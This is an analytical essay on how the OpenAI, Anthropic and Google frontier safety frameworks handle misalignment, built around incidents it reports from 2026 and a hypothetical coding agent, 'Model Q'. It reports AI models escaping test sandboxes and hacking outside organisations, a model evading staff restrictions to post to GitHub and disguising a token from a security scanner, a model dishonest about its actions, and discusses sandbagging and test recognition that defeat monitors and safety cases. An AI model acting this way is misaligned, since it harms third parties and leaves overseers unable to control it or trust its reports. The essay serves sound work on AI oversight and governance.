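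A developer can check a model's reviews by having people read a random sample of the transcripts it cleared, but this only catches common failures. If staff read 3,000 cleared transcripts and found nothing wrong, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 were bad. Among 9.2 million transcripts, some 9,000 could still be bad. Planting known examples of sabotage and counting how many the model flags would help more, provided the examples resemble what a real saboteur would do and the model can't tell them from real ones.

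Anthropic also asked Claude to review the August argument itself. The Next Web reports that the company gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what Anthropic knew. The model took 24 minutes. It disclosed its conflict of interest and called the section candid and largely faithful, but made several criticisms:

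- One part was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment, although it could have published an abstracted account.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worthwhile to address the first two in more detail. The point about leaked evaluations is especially relevant because in February Anthropic had supported its alignment assessment partly by claiming that there was little significant contamination of this kind. The leak also makes test recognition more likely, since a model may recognise a test it has seen in training.

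These criticisms are useful because people can check them against the company's records. The overall judgement that the section was largely faithful is harder to check, and it came from the model whose safety the section was about.

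## Did the incidents of 2026 fall inside any of these categories?

In 2026, AI models broke out of tests and training runs and got into outside systems that nobody had told them to enter. Most of these incidents related to a category in the company's framework, usually cybersecurity, but the framework required little during testing and training. OpenAI has since written requirements for training, in separate posts rather than in its Preparedness Framework.

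### The incidents

The best-known incident took place in July, during an internal OpenAI test of how well its models could hack. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. It had reduced their refusals and switched off its usual filters to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI (2026), the models got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, because they inferred that it might hold the solutions to the test.

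METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to understand how the test's scorer worked, while OpenAI first said it was to get the solutions. On either account, the agents were trying to get a better score. OpenAI states in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

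OpenAI's second major escape happened on 20 September, when a model in training used a mistake in the company's network settings to reach the internet, where it queried a public chatbot. Business Today reports that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome.

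On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had escaped testing and breached three organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) names Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and dates the misconfigured tests back to April. The models were apparently carrying out the tests' hacking exercises, but against real targets. In one case, Mythos 5's malicious software package ran on 15 systems.

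OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a less dramatic case from internal use, involving a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's staff told the model to post some results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service. The public benchmark it was working on had instructions to post results to GitHub, a public code-sharing site, so the model spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and posted them there. In another task, it disguised a password-like token so that a security scanner would not recognise it, and openly explained that this was the purpose. OpenAI paused access to the model, added safeguards and then restored limited access.

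### Which thresholds applied

| Incident | Stage | Closest category at the time | What the framework required |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Evaluation | Cybersecurity, where GPT-5.6 Sol was High | Security controls; misalignment safeguards only before large-scale internal deployment |
| OpenAI, September escape | Training | Cybersecurity, at Critical if the model matched Astra | At Critical, adequate safeguards during development |
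| OpenAI, long-running model | Limited internal use | Cybersecurity, if the model was High | Probably no misalignment safeguards, because the use was not large-scale |
| Anthropic, three organisations | Evaluation | None in the Responsible Scaling Policy fits well | An account of misalignment risk in regular Risk Reports |

OpenAI also had Research Categories for long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, which describe much of what its models did. But neither category has a threshold, so OpenAI would have had no duty under either, even if it had recognised the problem immediately.

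Anthropic's misalignment threshold concerns sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. The break-ins at three organisations during a test were serious, but they don't obviously meet that threshold. The Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold that might apply instead. Still, the duty to publish Risk Reports had some effect, because Anthropic raised its risk rating in August without having to decide whether any incident had crossed a threshold.

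If the same events had happened at Google, version 3.1 of its framework would probably have required little of the company. It requires someone to accept the risk only before external or high-risk internal deployment, and a hacking test is not clearly either. A model that escaped such a test might also reach the stealth threshold, but Google would then only have to assess the remaining risk periodically.

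Whether these incidents amount to loss of control is now partly a legal question. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Under the European definition, the July breach is a borderline case, because OpenAI failed to direct its agents but the two companies could stop them once they noticed. A court might reasonably call that a temporary loss of control, which is much less serious than the permanent kind that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind worry about most.

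### Duties that begin at deployment

Most of the duties that OpenAI's framework sets at the High level apply to deployment, and they extend to development only at the Critical level. This makes sense for misuse, because outsiders usually can't misuse a model before they have access to it. But a model being tested may already have tools, computing power and a route to the internet.

The model may also be less safe at that stage than at any later one. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, points out that models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training. Testers may also deliberately remove safeguards, as OpenAI did in July.

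The exception for Critical models can work, and it led OpenAI to slow Astra's development in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But OpenAI had learned of the danger by testing Astra. A company has to run dangerous tests on a model to learn whether it is dangerous enough to need protection during development, so safeguards that depend on the results may not be in place during those tests.

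Something close to this happened in July. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A sensible fix would be to assume before a hacking test that the model will do well, and to secure the test accordingly. This would slow down tests of weak models, but that is far less harmful than an attack on another company.

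OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework partly fills this gap, because it covers internal use in some cases. The research prototype was never intended for release, so the framework would cover it only if OpenAI read "internal use" broadly enough.

### Thresholds for ability and failures of behaviour

The Hugging Face breach took a lot of hacking skill, so a cyber threshold was relevant to it. But under such a threshold, a model that stays inside its test would get the same rating as an equally skilled one that leaves the test and attacks a third party's servers.

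The long-running model is a clearer example. OpenAI says that earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, whereas this one often kept trying. Part of the difference was ability, since the earlier models failed to find the weaknesses. The rest was persistence, which no threshold in OpenAI's framework measures directly. OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had missed these failures.

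Three US agencies have since written a definition based on behaviour. Their October guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that an action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. The two OpenAI escapes clearly fit this definition. Anthropic's cases are harder to classify, because a tester who assigns a hacking exercise and accidentally leaves a real target within reach has arguably directed at least part of the attack.

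A definition like this is useful for deciding what to report and when to stop a run, but less useful as a threshold, because a company finds out only afterwards that a model has met it. To act earlier, the company would need to predict behaviour from tests, which have well-known weaknesses. OpenAI currently combines fixed tests, observation of real use and AI auditors that search for bad behaviour, according to RBC-Ukraine. Fixed tests cover only known risks. The auditors can find new problems, but their results depend on how much access and computing power they have, and do not show how often a problem occurs in real use.

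One practical answer is to turn each incident into a test, as OpenAI did with the long-running model. It found that better results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use. When OpenAI replayed some of the old situations with the new safeguards, it caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and judged every one it missed to be of low severity. That is encouraging, although known failures are easier to catch than new kinds of failure.

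### Were these just failures of containment?

Someone could object that the categories matter little here, because the models reached the internet through a way out that somebody had left, and a company should fix its network before it argues about definitions. Meta's case fits this explanation well. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that a Meta model hacked an outside system after an independent testing company misconfigured its access. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured too, and so was OpenAI's network in September.

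The objection is partly right. Even if Anthropic had written a perfect definition of misalignment in April, its test environments would still have been connected to real organisations. Better isolation would have protected the victims whether or not the models were misaligned.

But the July breach at OpenAI doesn't fit as well, because the company had isolated the test and the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software. OpenAI also can't be sure it has fixed the last such flaw. When it later had its strongest models attack its improved defences, the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate across tasks that were supposed to be separate. In November, OpenAI concluded that sandboxes alone cannot restrain highly capable models, according to ITHome.

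Categories also affect how carefully a company configures a test. OpenAI left the July model unmonitored because it underestimated the model's capabilities, and thresholds exist to inform such decisions. Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the July activity under its expanded monitoring, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. This was OpenAI's own test, and it had the benefit of hindsight. The September alert is better evidence for the monitoring, since OpenAI did not know in advance what it was looking for. However, the model had already reached the internet by then, which shows the limits of monitoring.

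David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, offers a different version of the objection. In an essay that thezvi quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argues that people need to look beyond specific rules to the companies' culture. A careless company can follow a rule about testing and still test badly. But rules can help careful employees, who may find it easier to delay a test when they can point to a written requirement.

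### What OpenAI now requires before release

OpenAI responded in three stages. In its August post, it called for an approach that went beyond the Preparedness Framework and said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

The most concrete change was to monitoring. OpenAI had previously focused its monitoring on internal deployments and its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not monitored some other work in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

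This closes much of the gap between testing and deployment, but the rule still depends on OpenAI's estimate of a model's ability. If OpenAI again underestimated a model and judged it less capable than Sol, the rule would not cover it.

The September proposal went further. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, ideally in the form of a safety case. This would move the argument about safety from the end of training into the middle of it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the suggested contents:

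- **Alignment.** Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and check training data with both AI agents and people. They should also track how often the model recognises tests, and set levels at which this blocks further progress.
- **Containment.** They should attack their own sandboxes with versions of the model in training, and fix what they find.
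- **Monitoring.** They should watch runs live, store records that nobody can alter, and pause a run automatically when the system raises a serious alert.

The limit on test recognition is the most relevant of these to where misalignment sits in the frameworks, because it would be a threshold for something close to situational awareness. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no such threshold.

Automatic pauses will be harder to get right. Suppose OpenAI checks a million training episodes and ten contain an escape attempt. A monitor that catches 99% of attempts but wrongly flags one harmless episode in 1,000 would produce about 1,000 false alarms and ten real ones. Without a good second check, staff would either stop training constantly or learn to ignore the alerts. OpenAI uses automated investigators for that second check, so their reliability matters almost as much as the monitor's.

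The September guidelines are not binding, and they cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. The blogger thezvi doubted that they would be enough, but thought they would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully followed them.

OpenAI's November post covered the whole process in three stages. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes without live internet access. If its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, they stop the work automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. ITHome adds that this control is part of the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers don't have to build one into every experiment.

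Internal deployment needs different protection, because employees may give a model access to the internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal systems. OpenAI therefore relies more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring, particularly for attempts to get around security restrictions or send data where it should not go. For external deployment, OpenAI protects against misuse by customers as well as misalignment.

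This arrangement suits misalignment better than one that starts only at release, because the duties begin with the first stage and change as the model gains access. But OpenAI has published them as a description of its practice, so it might not have to amend the Preparedness Framework if it relaxed one of these controls.

OpenAI is letting some outsiders examine this stage too. ITPro reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. According to a company statement quoted by thezvi, the four outside evaluators' first assessments cover training and internal use and are meant to complement OpenAI's safety cases. The blogger thinks the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

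### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model behaved worse than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was not always honest with users about what it had done, and that it sometimes went ahead without permission or used outside tools when this might be unsafe (quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). OpenAI said the decision was separate from its pause in training after the September escape.

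OpenAI made this release decision on alignment grounds, but it is hard to find a written rule that required it. OpenAI has no threshold for deception and no published rule that a new model must be at least as well aligned as the last one. The September guidelines could not have been the basis either, since they do not cover deployment.

The cyber category could have supplied a reason for the decision. If GPT-6.1 Astra was as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra, it would also have been at the Critical threshold, and OpenAI would have needed safeguards robust to misalignment. Greater dishonesty would have weakened any claim that the model's values were sound, and exceeding its permissions would have weakened the claim that it followed instructions. But Jain's reported explanation was not based on the framework. Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, made because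 the model would not have been good for users.

That is somewhat reassuring, because if customers dislike models that lie and overstep, OpenAI has a commercial reason to hold them back even without a rule. But that incentive applies only to faults that customers would notice. A model that was pleasant to use but quietly sabotaged one safety experiment in 10,000 could still succeed commercially.

OpenAI could have a simple rule, such as requiring the Safety Advisory Group's approval to release any model that does significantly worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it deceives or exceeds its permissions. This would force a named group to consider the decline even when the new model was commercially attractive. The rule would not make the tests more reliable, and the predecessor might be a poor standard.

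The decision also stopped only one version of the model. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further, and its *Combatting adversarial distillation* already describes safeguards in GPT-6.2 Astra. Whether the later model fixed the two problems matters more for safety than the cancellation.

### Changes at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's framework has changed less in response to the incidents. Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July, before the company disclosed the breaches. Anthropic raised its risk rating and pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, which OpenAI then promised to match. Anthropic later delayed training by six weeks, but this is weaker evidence of a change because the company says no incident prompted it.

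Google's current framework dates from April, before the disclosures. The clearest joint change, still only planned, is a safety standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to form by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The US guidance from October would give this body a starting point. The guidance recommends that companies start or resume training runs, evaluations and deployments only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. This would extend the kind of approval Google now requires before deployment to training and evaluation, where most of these incidents happened.

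## How does the placement change the safety case?

A hypothetical model allows a cleaner comparison of the frameworks than the incidents of 2026, which involved different models at different stages of development. Model Q is a coding agent, and nobody can rule out that it has enough stealth and situational awareness to undermine human control. It meets OpenAI's definition of High capability in cybersecurity. It writes good research code but cannot replace a team of researchers. Thousands of its developer's engineers use it, some of them to maintain the software that controls access to model weights, and the developer also wants to sell it.

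The companies set different thresholds, so the comparison needs two more assumptions. The first is that Model Q's hacking also reaches Google's cyber threshold, defined as enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The second is that engineers rely on the model enough, and give it enough access, to meet the conditions of Anthropic's misalignment threshold.

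### The same model at three companies

Google would have to write two documents. For the stealth threshold, it would assess the residual risk of misalignment and repeat the assessment periodically. For the cyber threshold, it would write a safety case, which is more rigorous than the assessment but covers only the risk that people misuse the model's hacking ability.

The cyber safety case is required only before external release, while the misalignment assessment also covers high-risk internal use. Using the model to maintain access controls would count as high-risk, but most of the engineers' everyday coding might not, no matter how many of them use the model. Both documents require an unnamed "governance function" to accept the remaining risk.

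Google can also give a model to a few trusted testers without first assessing its dangerous capabilities, if the reviewers assume the model has reached a threshold and still accept the risk. That cautious assumption makes the exception reasonable for a small trial.

Anthropic would have to describe the risk in its next Risk Report. If it released Model Q and judged the model significantly more capable than any whose risks it had already analysed in public, it would also have to publish a separate analysis. The closest thing to a safety case is the strong argument that Model Q will not commit sabotage, which Anthropic expects to have but does not promise. The cyber rating would make no difference, because the Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold.

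The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide whether the report was adequate, and outside review would be required only if Anthropic's trustees asked for it. Once a published Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep to that description or track and report noteworthy changes. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That check could catch a missing Risk Report but not a weak one, because it does not examine the substance.

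OpenAI has no threshold for misalignment, but Model Q's cyber rating would still require it to write a fairly detailed argument about misalignment. OpenAI would need safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, unless it decided that the rule applies only to models that can also act alone for long periods. It records its safeguards in a Safeguards Report, which lists each way the harm could happen, the safeguards against it, evidence that they work, the remaining risk and any notable limitations. Before external release, the table of thresholds requires only safeguards against misuse.

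The Safety Advisory Group would review the report but could not block the model. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group's participation. The board can reverse those decisions.

OpenAI would probably do more than version 2 requires. In its November post on managing risk, OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before advancing to the next stage. But it says only that these decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas version 2 gives the group a role in every covered deployment.

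OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework could add another document, in which the company writes down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. The framework would definitely apply if OpenAI sold Model Q, but it covers internal use only in some cases.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) says that Google DeepMind has committed to safety cases, and Anthropic and OpenAI to "safety case-like documents". This was a fair summary of the policies at the time, but it is misleading for a model like this one, because Google's safety case would be about hackers, while OpenAI's less formal document would have to address the model's own behaviour.

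### Changing one feature at a time

If Model Q lost its cyber rating, it would be just as good at deceiving people and would still maintain the access controls, but the Preparedness Framework would only require OpenAI to continue its general research on these abilities. Google would no longer need the cyber safety case but would still have to assess misalignment, and Anthropic's duties would not change.

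Now suppose Model Q keeps its cyber rating and can also do the work of any research team at about the same cost. Google would have to write a safety case that deals with misalignment, and would recommend the strictest security level in its framework. Anthropic would recommend stricter arguments, and an outside reviewer would have to examine the Risk Report if Anthropic had redacted it heavily. The commitments to delay might also apply, depending on what competitors were doing.

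At OpenAI, the result would depend on whether the model counts as "superhuman". A model that merely matches human researchers is at least High in self-improvement, but High requires only security controls that the model's cyber rating already requires, so the new ability would add no requirements. If OpenAI judged the model to be a superhuman research scientist, it would be Critical, and OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also describes the Critical level as "fully automated AI R&D", so it might rate the model Critical even if it only matches human researchers.

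The number of users matters too. If only a dozen engineers used the original Model Q, OpenAI would no longer need safeguards against misalignment, because its rule covers internal deployment only when it is large-scale. Google would still have to assess the risk if those engineers worked on access controls.

Removing the model's stealth has the opposite effect. Google would no longer have to assess misalignment, and Anthropic's threshold would probably no longer apply. OpenAI's duties would stay the same, because they depend on the model's hacking ability rather than its ability to deceive.

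Each row in the table after the first changes the original model in one respect.

| Version of Model Q | Google 3.1 | Anthropic 3.4 | OpenAI version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | Residual risk assessment of misalignment for external and high-risk internal use; safety case on cyber misuse for external use | Account in a Risk Report; strong argument against sabotage expected but not promised | Safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use; safeguards against misuse for external use; security controls |
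| No cyber rating | Misalignment assessment only | No change | General research only |
| Can automate research | Adds a safety case that covers misalignment, for external and high-risk internal use | Adds stricter recommended arguments, outside review of a heavily redacted report, and delay in some circumstances | Adds nothing at High; at Critical, a halt until OpenAI specifies safeguards |
| A dozen internal users | No change if their work is high-risk | Threshold may not apply; Risk Report still covers the threat | Safeguards against misalignment no longer required |
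| No stealth | Cyber safety case only | Threshold probably does not apply; Risk Report still covers the threat | No change |
| **Who decides** | An unnamed governance function | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision |

### Which arguments could the company still make?

A company that owes a safety case for Model Q also needs an argument to put in it. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) distinguishes several kinds:

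- **Scheming inability:** the model is not capable of scheming.
- **Harm inability:** the model could not cause the harm even if it schemed.
- **Harm control:** safeguards would prevent the harm.
- **Alignment:** the model does not scheme, because tests would have revealed it before deployment or because the training was unlikely to produce a schemer.

The company can't rely on scheming inability, since Model Q's stealth is the reason for concern. Harm inability is also weak, because the model can already attack reasonably well-defended targets. That leaves harm control and alignment. The paper's example uses the first three arguments in turn, with evidence from alignment tests as support. For Model Q, the same approach would make harm control the main argument, so the company would have to test its monitors and sandboxes against an attacker who hacks at least as well as Model Q.

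The frameworks do not require this. OpenAI, and Google at its stealth threshold, could instead rely on evidence that Model Q is well-intentioned, even though the model may recognise the tests used to gather that evidence.

If Model Q had no cyber rating, it would be more plausible to claim that the model is unable to cause harm. That is a good reason for OpenAI to require less, but it applies mainly to harm that requires hacking. Model Q already has permission to change the access controls, so it could weaken them without hacking.

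*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* defines an alignment safety case as an argument that a system will not choose a course that could lead to egregious harm, "despite being able to do so". Its central evidence is theory about training techniques, whereas most such arguments rely on test results. In debate, AI systems argue against each other to help a judge assess their answers. If the theory is right, the argument depends less on whether the model behaved naturally during testing. But the paper is a sketch, and a company would still have to show that its training met the theory's assumptions.

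*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counts training and fine-tuning as development. Google and OpenAI could continue training the original Model Q with security controls but no argument about misalignment. Anthropic comes closer to the paper's standard, because its Risk Reports must explain how it decided whether to continue development.

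### Can a company argue about misalignment separately?

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats a safety case as a claim about a whole system in its context. The frameworks divide that claim by threshold, so one team may write about biological weapons, another about hackers and a third about the model's own behaviour. This division works well only if the separate cases don't share a hidden assumption.

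Suppose Model Q does badly on tests of whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon, and the company concludes that it needs no special safeguards there. If the model was sandbagging, meaning it failed those tests on purpose, the conclusion is wrong. The cyber safety case could be wrong too. Model Q can't easily fake the skill that earned its High rating, but it might be hiding skills that would raise the rating to Critical. It might also refuse harmful requests more reliably when it recognises a test, which would make the safeguards look better than they are.

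An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose a company has three safety cases, on biology, cybersecurity and misalignment. There is a 5% chance that the model's test results are not honest. Each case has a 1% chance of failing if the results are honest and a 20% chance if they are not. In either situation, the cases fail independently of each other.

P(at least one fails, if honest) = 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3.0%

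P(at least one fails, if not honest) = 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%

P(at least one fails) = 0.95 × 3.0% + 0.05 × 48.8% ≈ 5.3%

A company that assumed honesty would estimate the risk at 3.0%. Nearly half of the true figure comes from the possibility of dishonesty, which the company had given only a 5% chance.

The assumption matters even more for the chance that all three cases fail. If the results are certain to be honest, that chance is one in a million. With 5% doubt about their honesty, it is about one in 2,500, or 400 times as high. A company may be able to deal with one failed case while its other protections hold, but the same cause could defeat all of them.

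The shared assumption also changes what a company should do when it discovers a failure. Before anything goes wrong, each case has about a 2% chance of failing. If staff learn that the biological case has failed, the chance that the test results were dishonest rises from 5% to about 51%, and the chance that the cyber case also fails rises to about 11%. They should then re-examine the cyber case even if nothing has gone wrong there. Google says it may update its safety cases after incidents in its risk domains, but it does not require staff to reopen the cases in other domains after a failure in one.

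The example also suggests where extra work would do the most good:

| Improvement | Chance that at least one case fails |
|---|---|
| None | 5.3% |
| Halve one case's chance of failing when results are honest | 4.8% |
| Halve the chance that results are dishonest | 4.1% |
| Halve all three cases' chances of failing when results are honest | 3.9% |

Halving the doubt about the model's honesty helps almost as much as halving the ordinary failure rate of all three cases. But it might be much harder, because a company can strengthen a filter by a known method but may have no reliable way to tell whether a capable model is cooperating with its tests.

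These figures make the cases look more alike than they would be. A biological safety case that relies on low test scores depends heavily on the model's honesty, while one that assumes the model is dangerous and relies on keeping it away from untrustworthy people depends on it much less. A company can therefore partly protect itself by choosing arguments that would hold even if the model were dishonest.

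### Misalignment as a domain of its own

When misalignment is a separate domain, the company has to assess it even if no other threshold applies. Google and Anthropic would therefore still have to assess Model Q for misalignment if it lost its cyber rating. A separate domain also gives the company a reason to fund tests of deception and helps outsiders notice when an assessment is missing.

The drawback is that other teams may not see the model's honesty as their responsibility. For example, Anthropic's industry recommendations on automated research call for careful analysis of whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence about threats from the systems themselves. The recommendations on chemical and biological weapons contain nothing similar, although sandbagging could affect that evidence too.

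A supporter of separate domains could reply that the misalignment team can pass its findings on. Anthropic's Risk Reports must include an overall risk assessment as well as one for each threat, and the overall assessment is an obvious place to consider connections between threats. That works if Anthropic looks for assumptions the separate assessments share, but not if it just lists their ratings and concludes that several low risks add up to a low risk.

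### Misalignment as a condition on every other case

The alternative is to make every team consider whether the model might be working against them. The optional responses that OpenAI lists for sandbagging and undermining safeguards come close to this. Google also connects misuse and misalignment, describing research ability as a possible "cross-cutting risk factor" for both.

This approach requires the people whose conclusions depend on the problem to address it. If Model Q received a low score, the team writing its biological case would have to explain why the score was believable or plan for a model more capable than the score suggested.

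If every team is responsible for a question, they might all fail to investigate it properly. The biological team might assume a 1% chance that the model is sandbagging while the cyber team assumes 10% for the same model. A central reviewer could prevent this inconsistency by requiring every team to use the same estimate.

A central reviewer would not solve the other problem, which is that the company considers a model's honesty only when it writes a safety case for another risk. If Model Q had no cyber rating and no other dangerous capability that the company tracked, nobody would have to write a case that considered its honesty, even though it could still sabotage the access controls. A company that relied only on this approach would therefore miss some of the models it most needs to assess.

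### Misalignment as a subject for research

The calculation above also shows why a company might hesitate to set a threshold. The 5.3% figure depends on an estimated 5% chance of dishonest results, which nobody knows how to measure. The chance that at least one case fails would be 3.4% if the chance of dishonest results were 1%, and 9.8% if it were 15%. A rule that blocked release above 5% would give staff a strong reason to argue for a lower estimate, with little evidence to settle the argument.

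A research category lets the company improve its measurements before important decisions depend on them. The objection is that the company continues to release models in the meantime. A safety case that leaves out the possibility of dishonesty in effect puts its probability at zero, which is a more precise estimate than 5% and harder to defend.

OpenAI could answer that it doesn't need a probability. If it suspected sandbagging, it could assume the model was as capable as it could plausibly be and choose safeguards accordingly. This is a good answer, but version 2 does not require OpenAI to do this.

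OpenAI sometimes assumes that a model has crossed a threshold. It could make this a rule without first agreeing on a threshold for deception.

### A shared misalignment module

A company could combine these approaches by writing one misalignment argument for each model, or for a group of similar models, and making every other safety case cite it. This module would need to support at least three claims:

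1. The model's test results are close to its real abilities, or the company has allowed a large enough margin for the difference.
2. The safeguards would work even if the model tried to defeat them.
3. The model is unlikely to begin a harmful course of action on its own.

The biological case would mainly depend on the first claim and the cyber case on the first two. The module would also list what would invalidate it, such as new permissions, further training, or evidence that the model recognised tests more often than staff had believed. If the module were invalidated, reviewers would have to reconsider every case that cited it.

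For Model Q, the first claim would probably be the hardest to support. Staff could compare its test results with its performance in ordinary work. They could also train it a little on a task it had failed and see how much it improved. A large, sudden improvement would suggest the model already had the ability and had been hiding it. A small improvement would be less informative, because the training might have failed to bring the ability out.

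The second claim would depend partly on whether monitors can rely on the model's written reasoning. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's September guidelines advise developers to hide that reasoning from automated graders during training. The misalignment module would have to record whether the company followed such a rule, since an outside reviewer could not easily tell from the finished model.

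The companies already have some parts of a shared module. Google assesses misalignment at its stealth threshold, and OpenAI reuses safeguards across deployments where it can. Anthropic accepts in its recommendations that a developer might provide one analysis for a broad category of models. A shared module would connect this work to the other safety cases, so a biology reviewer could see which assumptions about the model's honesty were still in doubt.

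One mistake in the module could spread to every case, but the cases already depend on the model's honesty, whether or not anyone writes that down. A module would make that dependence visible and give one team enough time and staff to examine it.

A better version of the objection is that a central team could replace several independent checks with one. Suppose three teams each have an independent 50% chance of noticing that a model is sandbagging. The chance that all of them miss it is 12.5%. If they stop looking because a central team with the same 50% chance has taken over, the chance of missing it rises to 50%. In practice, the three teams would probably use similar tests and make some of the same mistakes, so the difference would be smaller. The company should still let them keep their own checks and challenge the module when their evidence contradicts it.

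A module could also cause delays, since one unfinished document might hold up several decisions. Managers would then be tempted to approve it too quickly. To reduce this pressure, the company could let a team proceed without relying on the module's claim about test results if the team assumed that the model had the dangerous capability. In the earlier example, if the biological team did this and used safeguards that worked whether or not the model cooperated, the chance that its case would fail if the test results were dishonest would drop from 20% to 1%. The chance that at least one of the three cases failed would drop from 5.3% to 4.7%.

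The module would need its own trigger. If it were required only when another team wrote a safety case, Model Q would no longer need one if it lost its cyber rating. Google's stealth threshold could be the trigger, or the company could require a module for any model that has access to sensitive internal systems. The second option would be easier to apply, because staff can check a model's permissions more easily than its ability to deceive them.

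OpenAI could include such a module in the rewrite of its framework that Constantin reported in August. Google could let the safety cases at its other thresholds cite the stealth assessment. Anthropic might then have to respond, because it has committed to making "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than its own and would cost it no more to adopt. It would not necessarily have to delay any models in the meantime.
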